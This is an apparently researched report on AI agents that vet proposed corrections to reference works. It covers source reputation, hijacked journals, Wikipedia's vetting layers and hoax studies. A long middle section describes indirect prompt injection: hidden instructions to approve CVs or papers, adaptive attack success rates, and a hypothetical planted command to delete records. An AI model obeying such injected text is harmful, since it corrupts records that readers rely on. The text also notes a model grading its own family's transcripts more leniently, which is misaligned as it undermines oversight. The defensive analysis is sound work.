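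The ratings helped most when the model saw them beside the evidence as it wrote its answer. Using the website's ratings to rank passages lowered both models' scores by about three points, and filtering out pages from low-rated outlets made almost no difference. A reputable outlet may have nothing relevant to say about a claim, and a page from an unreliable one may help explain where a rumor came from. Turning a detailed description into a single number also loses information.

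People also found these claims difficult. Four language-technology researchers judged a sample of 20 and got about half right, whether or not they saw the ratings.

### Borrowed reputations

The simplest way to borrow a site's reputation is to publish something there. Many respected sites host blogs, reviews, preprints or paid announcements that their editors haven't checked. For instance, work by a scholar whom Ibrahim and colleagues invented appeared on established academic sites without peer review. A newspaper's site may also carry a company's paid press release in a design similar to its news. In these cases the site is genuine and its usual owner controls it, so checking the domain won't reveal the problem.

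A domain can also change hands if its owner fails to renew it. In *Journal hijacking*, Abalkina, who studies academic fraud at Freie Universität Berlin, describes how a fraudulent publisher registered the old domain of the *Russian Law Journal* after the journal stopped publishing. The publisher set up a site under the same name and accepted hundreds of papers in various disciplines. Web of Science, a leading citation database, then indexed them. An agent that remembered the journal's good reputation would have recognized the address but missed the change of owner.

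Other fraudsters register a domain that looks almost the same as the real one. In 2024 one publisher cloned 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer and other large companies. Abalkina reports that the pages were identical to the originals except for a slightly different domain. Models may be vulnerable to this because they seem to identify publishers partly by how closely a label resembles a familiar name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when it was labelled with its full name, but only 53 percent when it was labelled with its genuine X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impersonator could exploit such gaps.

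The cloned and expired sites are both hijacked journals, meaning that a fraudster has taken a real journal's title, identification number and other details and charges authors to publish. The hijackers often choose small journals that appear only in print, because the fake site may then be the only one a search can find. Retraction Watch's public list of hijacked journals has over 400 entries, and Abalkina, who helps run it, adds 70 to 80 a year.

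Some hijacked journals have entered Scopus, a large bibliographic database owned by Elsevier. *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (Abalkina, 2024) found at least 67 cases since 2013. Scopus had indexed unauthorized papers from 44 of these journals and displayed a compromised homepage link for 34, with 11 in both groups. In September 2023, 41 were still affecting its records. Some of the papers had spread from Scopus to ORCID and a World Health Organization database of COVID-19 research.

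Scopus covers more than 27,000 active journals, according to The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024), so hijacking affects well under 1 percent of them. But a single hijacked journal can add many papers. By mid-May 2021, Scopus had indexed nearly 3,200 articles that year from one of them, as Retraction Watch reported in *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world's leading databases* (2021). In the previous five years, it had indexed fewer than 100 a year under that title. The low overall rate also does little to protect a gatekeeper, because a dishonest submitter can choose a hijacked journal on purpose.

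*Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025) describes how some hijackers contacted databases such as Scopus, posed as the real editors and requested corrections, persuading the managers to add links to the counterfeit sites. People approved these false changes, so human review doesn't protect a database if the reviewers also accept a false identity.

Looking up a source in a trusted database is normally safer than following the submitter's link, but for those 34 journals the database's own link could have led the agent to the hijacker. Scopus removed the bad links in December 2023 by deleting all its journal homepage links, but iSchools' *Hijackers Target Scopus* cites a June 2024 report by Abalkina that hijackers were still getting into Scopus.

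### Wikipedia's list of disputed sources

In 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia created a public list of "perennial sources," whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They rate each source as generally reliable, marginally reliable or generally unreliable. They can also deprecate a source, which prohibits most uses of it, or blacklist its links because of persistent abuse such as spam.

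Editors reach these ratings by discussing a source's record on a public noticeboard, sometimes through a formal request for comments from the wider community, and the discussions are publicly archived. In 2017, before the list existed, editors prohibited most citations of the *Daily Mail* because of its reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. An article may still cite the newspaper for what it says about itself. The list is not meant to approve or ban a source for every purpose.

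Many ratings depend on the subject. As of June 2024, editors considered Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, but this rating didn't cover its other reporting or its local affiliates. They consider the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally reliable on that topic except where Israel or Zionism is involved.

The rating for the technology site CNET depends on when an article was published. Editors consider its articles reliable up to October 2020, when the company Red Ventures bought it, and have no consensus about the next two years. They consider later articles generally unreliable because CNET began publishing error-filled articles written with AI. The domain stayed the same, so a gatekeeper that gave it a single score would misjudge some articles.

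Critics say the list is biased against conservatives. In 2019 editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, and in 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, called the list a blacklist. An editorial in *The Times* had earlier suggested that editors disliked the *Daily Mail*'s opinions more than its errors. Others object that the public doesn't know who the volunteer editors are or how anyone vets them.

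Defenders reply that the list also gives poor ratings to left-wing outlets such as Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats, that editors try to separate political bias from factual reliability, and that anyone can read the editors' arguments. The left-wing entries show that editors don't target only conservatives, but they don't show that editors apply the same standard to both sides. Settling that would require comparing the outlets' error rates with their ratings.

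Replacing the list with a model's judgment wouldn't remove this problem, since the models in two of the studies above also favored left-leaning or centrist outlets. Critics of the list can at least challenge a written decision and have a way to get it changed. A gatekeeper could use the list's explanations as notes beside the evidence, as in the more successful CONFACT tests. But most websites have no entry, and other language editions of Wikipedia have different standards. The Persian edition, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media.

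### True corrections from small sources

An agent that accepts only well-known domains will refuse many true corrections. Grok at first refused the correction to Charlie Savage's entry partly because the source was self-published. A gatekeeper that misjudged outlets as often as GPT-4o mini did, and refused every correction that relied on an outlet it distrusted, would refuse a third of the true corrections that cited reliable news sites.

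For village history or a minor language, the best source may be a local society's website or a specialist's blog. Institutions can also be wrong about the people they have power over. Schuster and colleagues generally favor trusting institutions, but point out that powerful interests can capture them and that marginalized individuals may sometimes be more credible.

A self-published source should be enough for some facts. A choir's own website is good evidence of its rehearsal times, if the choir controls the site. It is much weaker evidence that the choir is the best in the country, or that a newspaper's criticism of it was false. The agent should consider whether the author is in a position to know the fact and what the author would gain by lying about it.

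### Checking the page itself

A gatekeeper can check each of the things that a familiar domain seems to guarantee.

| Question | What the agent can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site? | The exact address in two independent registers, the domain's registration date, and archived copies from different years | A register may contain a hijacked link, and an honest site may be new |
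| Did an editor review the page? | The author, the section of the site, and labels such as "sponsored" or "preprint" | The site may not label such pages clearly |
| Is a journal article genuine? | The publisher named in Crossref and the ISSN Portal, a register of journals | The journal's new owner may be a fraudster |
| Does the page support the change? | The passage that states the exact fact, read without the outlet's name | A fabricated page can support the change perfectly |

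Some signs of a hijacked journal are easy for software to detect. Abalkina notes that genuine DOIs always begin with 10, whereas some hijackers print invented ones beginning with 12, 16 or 20. Other warning signs are a recently and anonymously registered domain, papers unrelated to the journal's title, and back issues that nobody can open. Hijackers sometimes register real DOIs, so a real DOI doesn't prove that a journal is genuine. Crossref suspended one member, Springer Global Publications, which had cloned the sites of major publishers' journals.

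In February 2026, Wikipedia blacklisted the web archive Archive.today after reports that it had altered saved pages. An agent that needs to know what a site used to look like should therefore compare copies from more than one archive where it can.

An outlet's name can change how a model reads the text, so the order of the checks matters. The agent could first read the page without the outlet's name and log its claims and evidence. Software could then reveal the name, along with any notes on the outlet's record for that subject and period. If the agent's view of the evidence changes, the log would show that the name was responsible.

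A domain's reputation can determine how much more evidence the agent needs, so an unfamiliar blog should prompt a longer search than an official register. The agent shouldn't publish or refuse a change because of reputation alone, since even a page on a famous domain may be a paid announcement or a copy of somebody else's report.

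## Can submitted evidence give the agent instructions?

To check a submission, an agent has to read text written by strangers, which may contain instructions to the agent. Planting such instructions is called indirect prompt injection. Unlike a false statement, it works only if the agent follows them. Security researchers have used the term "prompt injection" since 2022, and Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*.

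### One stream of text

The agent's operator writes its rules, such as which sources to accept and when to refuse a change. For each submission, software joins these rules to the proposed change, the submitter's explanation and the text of any page the agent has opened. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has written a verdict or a command for one of its tools.

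The software can put markers around the submission, and developers can train the model to give the operator's rules priority. Both steps make the model more likely to treat the submission as evidence, but neither guarantees it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks developers may never find an equally complete fix.

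In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. A gatekeeper agent is in much the same position, since it reads documents from people who want a particular verdict.

He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy." In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Here, that power is write access to the database, which the gatekeeper has and a submitter doesn't.

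### Where a submission can carry instructions

An agent reads many things that a person may never notice:

- The edit summary or ticket. It is in plain view, but in an unattended system nobody has to look at it before the decision.
- The body of a cited page. A person checking one fact in a long report will probably read only the relevant paragraph.
- Hidden text. A web page or PDF can contain words that are invisible on the screen, and software that extracts the text still collects them.
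- Metadata. Page descriptions, document properties and the descriptions of images for blind readers usually stay out of sight.
- Images. A model that examines screenshots or photographs also reads the words in them.
- Text that other software passes along, such as an error message or an old comment that quotes an outsider.

The last of these is easy to overlook because the text seems to come from the operator's own system. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an agent that sorts failures in automated website tests. The agent read a customer's note that had ended up in a failure message. One of the three open models Mikhalev tested acted on the note in 156 of 165 cases, although he reports that "the walls held." Sorting failure reports is similar to handling correction tickets, so a gatekeeper could have the same weakness.

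Prompt injection through images has also defeated defenses that looked effective at first. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), 16 percent of fixed attacks succeeded against one type of web agent protected by a defense called SnapGuard, but 81 percent succeeded after the attackers adapted to it. Across the defended agents, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average. A map service that accepts photographs of shopfronts as evidence would have to consider this risk.

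### Hidden instructions to reviewers

The closest documented parallel to a submission with hidden instructions comes from scholarly peer review. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examined 18 such manuscripts and found four types of instruction. The simplest was a request for a positive review, and the most elaborate was a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

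Lin rejects the defense that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favored the authors. Someone setting a trap could have asked for an unusual but harmless phrase, which would have exposed the reviewer without improving the paper's chances. Lin thinks the authors' motives probably varied, from copying a trick without much thought to calculated manipulation.

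The 18 manuscripts don't show how common the practice was. Authors could add an instruction for the review and remove it before publication, so a search of public papers would miss it. A submitter could do the same with a cited web page, which is another reason for the agent to save what it read.

Lin reports that Elsevier prohibits peer reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature permits limited use if the reviewer discloses it. A ban protects a journal only if reviewers follow it, and it can't help a gatekeeper, because the operator has chosen a model as the reviewer. The operator could instead reject any document that contains hidden instructions. The operator should be slower to reject the correction that the document was submitted to support, because an honest submitter may have cited somebody else's page without knowing what was in it.

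The manuscripts show that some authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but not whether any got a better review. Experiments have shown that such attempts can succeed. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) reports manipulating AI-assisted reviews with hidden text refined over repeated attempts.

Irrelevant text can also affect a model's judgment even when it contains no instruction. In Germani and Spitale's experiments, models rated the same passage differently depending on who was named as its author. Newer models still show some of this bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. An operator can reduce this effect by removing from a submission anything irrelevant to the proposed change,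 including praise for the source and statements about who prepared it.

Attackers also find it easier to change what an agent says than what it does. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 web tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts on each. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41 percent of tasks when the attacker wanted only a different answer, and in 8 percent when the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81 and 29 percent. A gatekeeper's verdict is an answer, but software then publishes the change, so an attacker may be able to alter the record just by changing the answer.

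### How well models resist

Early tests used fixed attacks, which researchers wrote in advance and did not revise when they failed. By mid-2025, these rarely worked on the leading models. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues let a language model rewrite the attacks in response to each defense. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the success rate against twelve published defenses from nearly zero to over 90 percent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks bypassed eight defenses more than half the time.

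Attackers still had an advantage in late 2026, although the best models had improved. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and tested other models with them. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1 percent of cases with one attempt and in 1 percent with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2 percent of cases against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and in between 24 and 53 percent against most others.

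Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested Google's models with a much more persistent attacker. The attacker consisted of eight teams of two AI agents, which shared notes on what had worked. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, or 320 in total. This attacker beat Gemini 3.7 Flash in 94 of 100 scenarios. The tasks differed from Gray Swan's, and the researchers had turned off the defenses that Google runs outside the model, so the number of attempts explains only part of the difference in results.

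| Test | Model and conditions | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, using Gray Swan's recorded attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 without special injection defenses | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% |
| Anthropic, adaptive attacks on coding agents | Claude Fable 5.1 and its fallback model, with injection detectors | 200 per scenario | 12.8% of attempts; at least one success in 36 of 40 scenarios |
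| The same test | The same models without the detectors | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts; at least one success in 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon without outside defenses | 150 or 320 | 13% or 34% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 320 | 99% of scenarios for each |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Seven models | Original attack only, or up to 64 | 0.5–4%, or 31–95%, depending on the model |

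When a filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking or biological weapons, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's harder coding test, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64 percent of the requests, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An operator therefore needs to know which model is answering. Most corrections to a reference work probably wouldn't trigger such a filter, but a correction to an article about a computer virus might.

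The number of attempts matters even when each one has little chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Claude Opus 5 failed 0.4 percent of the time after one of Gray Swan's attacks. The formula predicts about 5.8 percent after 15, reasonably close to the reported 4.8 percent. At 0.1 percent per attempt, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which is one argument for limiting repeated attempts.

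Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests let attackers make many attempts and practice on the exact system they will attack, advantages that real attackers usually lack. A public gatekeeper may provide both. Grokipedia published each decision with its reasons, and the median decision took about three minutes. At that speed, one person submitting changes one at a time could make 150 attempts in seven and a half hours.

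Published reasoning may help an attacker even more than a bare verdict does. Kurakin and colleagues compared attackers that could and could not see the target model's reasoning. One attacker never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when the reasoning was hidden, but succeeded in 8 percent of scenarios when it was visible. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, visible reasoning raised the rate from 27 to 39 percent. A gatekeeper can keep its full reasoning in a private log and still give submitters a short explanation based on the evidence, which they need to correct honest mistakes.

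A model's resistance also depends on which model the attacker uses. Three older Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13 percent of scenarios. A model that resists attacks in one test may not do so for long, because attackers can switch to better models.

None of these tests involved a gatekeeper, and their attackers often had goals that a model could recognize as harmful. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers tried to steal private data, destroy files or move money. Accepting an edit is a normal part of a gatekeeper's job, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help much. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their attackers harmless goals unrelated to the task. Their results are probably the better guide for a gatekeeper, even though their agents did errands such as booking tutoring sessions.

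Some additional defenses reduce the risk. Anthropic's products use detectors to look for injected instructions in what the agent reads, and a filter to block dangerous actions. In a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.64 percent of attempts succeeded without these defenses and none succeeded with both turned on. But the attackers had developed these attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new one. The action filter might also help a gatekeeper less, since publishing a false correction looks exactly like publishing a true one.

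David C is wary of filters that search for known attack phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He also advises operators to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection altogether.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Because the model may fail, David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit the damage it can do. He also endorses the principle that when a model reads something from an outsider, it should have no more power than that outsider. The principle comes from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

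The operator of a gatekeeper can start by splitting the work between a model and ordinary code. The model reads the submission and its evidence, then fills in a form with a few fixed fields. It has no tools, so it can't open the database, send messages or publish anything. The code checks the form and passes it to a program that can make only certain kinds of change. An instruction in the evidence may still influence what the model writes on the form, but it can't give the model any tools.

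CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same idea to more complicated tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model receives the trusted request and writes a plan without seeing any outside material. A quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against a set of permissions before each tool call.

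Suppose a gatekeeper's plan is to read a publisher's page, extract the year of publication and update one record. The page could contain an instruction to email the database's contents to a stranger. The quarantined model might copy the stranger's address into its answer, but the plan has no step for sending email. Even if the plan had such a step, the permissions could require the recipient's address to come from the operator.

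According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. AgentDojo uses fixed attacks, which the leading models had learned to resist by late 2025 anyway. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack.

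The interpreter can also have flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. A gatekeeper may not need such a language, because it follows almost the same steps for every correction. Its operator could write the plan once by hand and leave out the privileged model.

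*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested such limits, using Progent, which enforces an agent's permissions outside the model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one, so this attack was probably weak. The researchers call the comparison with other defenses suggestive rather than conclusive.

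*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defense that relied on the model eventually failed when attackers typed instructions directly to the model to make it reveal secrets. The strongest of these defenses lasted 247 to 277 rounds. A filter on the model's output, however, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task is easier than a gatekeeper's, presumably because the operator knows which secret it must block. An operator can't list all the false values a gatekeeper might encounter, because an operator who already knew the correct values would not need the agent.

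### A form with four fields

In an invented example, a library catalog gives a book's publication year as 1987. A submitter asks to change it to 1978 and links to a web page. Separate software downloads the page and gives its text to the reader model, which may return only four things.

| Field on the form | What the model returns | What ordinary code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 | It is the record named in the submission |
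| Field | Year of publication | The public may request changes to this field |
| Value | 1978 | It is a four-digit year and not in the future |
| Supporting passage | The sentence that gives the year | It is short, contains 1978 and appears word for word in the saved page |

The code discards any other text and rejects any form that fails a check. If the form passes and the evidence is good enough, another program changes that one value.

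Suppose the page contains a hidden instruction to delete every other book by the same author. The reader model might attempt to follow this instruction, but the form doesn't allow deletion requests and the model has no tool for deleting records. If the model returns the number of another record, the code rejects it. The instruction also can't change the operator's rules or get the next submission approved, as long as the operator starts the reader afresh each time.

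This limits how much an attacker gains from each success. An agent with full access to the database could damage thousands of records after reading one bad page. With the form, an attacker who wanted to change 1,000 records would have to succeed 1,000 times, and the operator would have many more chances to notice.

The form gives less protection when a field can hold almost anything. A year has few possible values, but a paragraph of biography can contain any accusation the submitter likes. A link can send readers to a harmful site, so the code might accept links only to addresses on an approved list.

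Even for a year, the form doesn't show whether the value is true. If the book came out in 1987 and the submitter's page gives 1978, the false date passes all four checks.

Hidden text could also get around the check on the supporting passage. The visible page might show the correct year while a hidden sentence contains the wrong one and an instruction to use it. The code would find that sentence in the saved text and accept it. To prevent this, software could take a picture of the page and search only the words that appear in it. The attacker would then have to put the false date where people could see it, which would at least make the deception easier to discover later.

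The supporting passage is also a stranger's text, so it could contain instructions. In an unattended system, another model usually decides whether the passage is good enough evidence. The operator can restrict this model's answer to "supported," "contradicted" or "unclear," but an instruction in the passage might still push it toward the wrong one. Keeping the passage short leaves less room for such an instruction but doesn't rule it out.

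An unattended gatekeeper therefore can't fully follow the principle that David C endorses. Under that principle, a model that has read submitters' text should have no power to publish, because submitters have none, yet the software publishes based on the model's verdict. Keeping the search for confirmation separate from the submission helps, but that search also returns pages written by strangers. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

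## How well do Wikipedia's people and bots catch false material?

Wikipedia publishes most changes immediately and relies on volunteers and software to find the bad ones afterward, which is nearly the opposite of how a gatekeeper agent works. It also keeps its page histories, so researchers can measure how long false material lasted. Their results are a more realistic standard for judging an agent than perfection.

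### The layers of checking

A few checks take place before readers can see a change. The edit filter compares each edit with patterns that volunteers have written, such as someone deleting an entire page. The English Wikipedia turned it on in March 2009, as Aude (2009) reported in *Abuse Filter is enabled* in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*. Depending on the pattern, the filter can log the edit, warn the editor before saving it or block the user. Everything below the first four rows of the table happens after publication.

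| Layer | When it acts | What it checks | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit filter | Before saving | Known patterns of abuse and common beginners' mistakes | A well-written false statement |
| Link blacklist | Before saving | Links to banned sites | New sites, and citations without a link |
| Page protection | Before saving | Whether the editor has enough experience | Pages that nobody thought to protect |
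| Pending changes | Before most readers see the edit | Edits by new or unregistered users on selected pages | False statements that look reasonable to the reviewer |
| ClueBot NG | Usually within seconds | Edits that resemble past vandalism | Plausible errors |
| Patrol of recent changes and new pages | Minutes to months later | Anything that looks suspicious to a volunteer | Subjects the volunteer doesn't know |
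| Watchlists | When a follower of the page next looks | Changes to pages an editor has chosen to follow | Pages that nobody follows |
| Discussion and blocking | After someone objects | Disputed text and the people who keep adding it | Anything that nobody has noticed |

Protecting a page doesn't have to make it out of date. Only highly experienced editors can change Wikipedia's article on Donald Trump, but they updated it 185 times in the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch. Grokipedia approved one change to its own Trump article in that time, according to Gildersleve's *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future* (2025).

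### ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG, which began running in 2010, is Wikipedia's best-known unattended reviewer. It scores new edits by how closely they resemble vandalism, undoes those above a threshold and leaves the editor a message. Because it can only restore an earlier version, it can't add a new falsehood, although it can bring back an old one by undoing a true correction.

ClueBot NG's operators choose its threshold by deciding what share of good edits they are willing to have it wrongly revert. In November 2010 they had set this false-positive rate at 0.25 percent, according to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). One participant in the trial complained that a wrongly reverted user could feel "prey to a machine" and face an arduous appeal. The bot's page later gave a stricter rate of 0.1 percent, at which the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism, down from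 about 55 percent at 0.25 percent.

The bot wrongly undoes 0.25 percent of good edits, but a much larger share of its reverts can be wrong when most edits are good. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism. The bot would undo 275 of them, along with about 24 of the 9,500 good edits, so 8 percent of its reverts would be wrong. If only 200 edits were vandalism, the bot would undo 110 of them and again about 24 good edits, so 18 percent of its reverts would be wrong. The numbers of vandal edits are invented, but any gatekeeper that mostly receives good submissions has the same problem.

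Wikipedia's records offer a rough comparison. The share of ClueBot NG's reverts that someone later undid fell from about 16 percent at the beginning to about 8 percent in June 2023 (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023, *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*). Some of the undone reverts were probably right, since vandals can undo them too. The reason the share fell is unknown. The maintainer said that, as far as they knew, nobody had retrained the model or changed its thresholds since Wikipedia approved it. The bot may have become more accurate because the edits changed, or fewer people may have been checking its reverts.

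The bot also reverts far fewer edits than it used to. It averaged between 1,500 and 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, but only 150 to 200 from September 2022 to June 2023. Vandalism may have declined, or edit filters may have stopped more of it before it reached the bot. The maintainer also suspected that server limits were holding the bot back. An operator therefore can't use the number of changes its software blocks to judge how much bad material is arriving.

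ClueBot NG detects bad behavior but doesn't check facts. It can detect an insult in a biography, but changing a birth year from 1874 to 1847 gives it very little to detect. Information about the editor can help. Researchers built a vandalism classifier for Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone can edit. It relied mostly on characteristics of the user making the edit, and it could catch 89 percent of vandalism while reducing patrollers' workload by 98 percent.

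### How long hoax articles survive

The largest study of deliberate falsehoods on Wikipedia, *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), covers 21,218 hoax articles, which describe people, events or things that never existed. It includes every English Wikipedia article that a volunteer patrolled, an editor flagged as a hoax and the community then deleted.

Volunteers patrolled 80 percent of new articles within an hour of creation and 95 percent within a day. Editors flagged 90 percent of hoaxes within an hour of the patrol, 92 percent within a day and 96 percent within a month. About 1 percent lasted more than a year. The hoax figures include only hoaxes that somebody eventually discovered, so the true survival rate must be higher.

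A hoax that survived its first day was much more likely to last, with a 50 percent chance of surviving for at least another month and an 18 percent chance of surviving for another year. The first check seems to catch the clumsy hoaxes, leaving the skillful ones for later checks.

In the same data, human patrollers flagged 12,901 hoaxes and passed 2,692, which suggests a false acceptance rate of roughly 17 percent. Gatekeeper agents could aim for a lower rate, but the comparison would be fair only if they faced similar hoaxes and didn't reject many more genuine articles.

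Most of the hoaxes had few readers. Among the 1,175 that survived for at least a week, the median received three views a day, and 1 percent received 100 or more. But 24 hoaxes received over 10,000 views each before editors caught them. One of the most elaborate hoaxes described an invented war called the Bicholim conflict. Editors gave the article "good article" status, a mark of quality, which it kept for about five years until someone exposed the hoax in 2012.

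### People and classifiers

Kumar and colleagues also tested how well ordinary readers could recognize a hoax. They arranged 64 successful hoaxes and 64 similar-looking real articles in 320 pairs and showed each pair to ten paid raters. The raters could read both articles but not search the web. They picked the hoax 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A classifier scored 86 percent on the same pairs.

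The raters tended to suspect short articles with few links, but the hoaxes were often longer than the genuine articles. The classifier could use information that the raters couldn't see, including the creator's earlier edits and mentions of the subject in other articles. When the researchers limited it to the articles' appearance, its accuracy fell to 47 percent. The experiment therefore shows how useful this background information is, but provides little evidence about whether software reads an article better than a person does.

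Kumar and colleagues found that 25 percent of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3 percent of ordinary articles. But new accounts also created 25 percent of the articles that editors wrongly flagged as hoaxes. A gatekeeper that distrusted new accounts would catch more hoaxes but also turn away newcomers who knew their subject and hadn't yet learned Wikipedia's style.

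Mentions in other articles can mislead a checker too. About 24 percent of successful hoaxes were first mentioned elsewhere on Wikipedia less than an hour before they were created, compared with under 5 percent of ordinary articles. Unregistered users made 45 percent of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, and the researchers suspect that many were the hoaxers working without logging in. An agent that searches Wikipedia for confirmation would find such mentions, so it should check when each one was added.

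Later research suggests that hoaxers choose subjects people are already reading about. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, studied 83 well-known hoaxes. For each hoax, they took the articles it linked to and calculated (*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*), where *b* is those articles' median traffic in the week before the hoax was created and *a* is their median traffic in the week after. If traffic fell from 300 to 100, the score would be 0.5. Hoaxes scored higher on average than ordinary articles created on the same days. A gatekeeper might therefore expect more false submissions when a subject is in the news, which is also when honest people send more corrections.

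*Hoaxpedia* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) compared 311 hoaxes with about 30,000 real articles on similar subjects. The two groups had nearly the same reading level and median sentence length (about 22 words in the hoaxes and 21 in the real articles). The best language models tested still did fairly well when given the full text, with an F1 score of about 0.8 out of 1. F1 combines the share of hoaxes a classifier finds with the share of its accusations that are right. Models given only the first sentence of each article did worse.

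A simpler classifier that saw only the dates of edits scored between 0.80 and 0.88. It may partly have recognized hoaxes that people had already found, because the edit history of a hoax often ends with a burst of activity as editors discuss deleting it. A gatekeeper has to decide before any of those edits exist, so these scores may overstate how well the classifier would do as one.

### False statements in real articles

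Most submissions to a gatekeeper change one fact, so studies of entire hoax articles are an imperfect guide. A false sentence in a real article is harder to study because Wikipedia has no tag that marks a single fact as false, so some researchers have inserted errors themselves to see whether they would be caught.

In 2004, the communications researcher Alexander Halavais added 13 errors to different articles, and editors removed all of them within a few hours. But he had used one account, so anyone who found one error could find the rest in the account's list of edits. In a later experiment, the philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted 36 false statements about dead philosophers in a way that made them harder to connect. Editors removed between a third and a half within 48 hours, and he then removed the others. Both experiments are old and small, but the difference between their results suggests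 that editors catch many more errors when they can see all of a contributor's edits.

Removing good material may be even easier. The writer Gwern Branwen deleted 100 external links from Wikipedia articles, and editors restored only three. Some editors may have thought the articles were no worse without the links, so the result doesn't mean they would have missed 97 percent of serious damage. But it suggests that a gatekeeper should examine requests to delete a source as carefully as requests to add one.

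False statements last longer when they have a plausible reference. In *An article is a construct*, a 2013 essay in *The Signpost*, Resident Mario describes three ways to insert a falsehood: add it with no reference, attach a real source that doesn't support it, or invent a source. Editors often remove an unreferenced statement or mark it "citation needed", which requires no knowledge of the subject. To reject a referenced statement, they have to find the source and read it. Few do this, especially if the source is a book that isn't online. The reference also makes the statement look as if somebody has already checked it.

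According to the essay, even reviewers who award quality marks seldom verify the sources, and many don't know the subject. Minh Nguyễn, an editor, described in the comments how he left a source unchecked. In 2008 he nominated for deletion a hoax article about a mayor called Chen Fang, because news reports named someone else as mayor. The hoaxer produced a source behind a paywall. Nguyễn thought it "sounded fishy" and promised to check it when he returned to campus, but never did.

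The essay itself contained an error copied from Wikipedia, that a famous false claim about the journalist John Seigenthaler had stayed on the site for more than nine months. A reader pointed out that the claim had lasted four months, from May to September. A vandal had changed the number on Wikipedia in November 2012, and nobody had corrected it by the time the essay appeared the following February.

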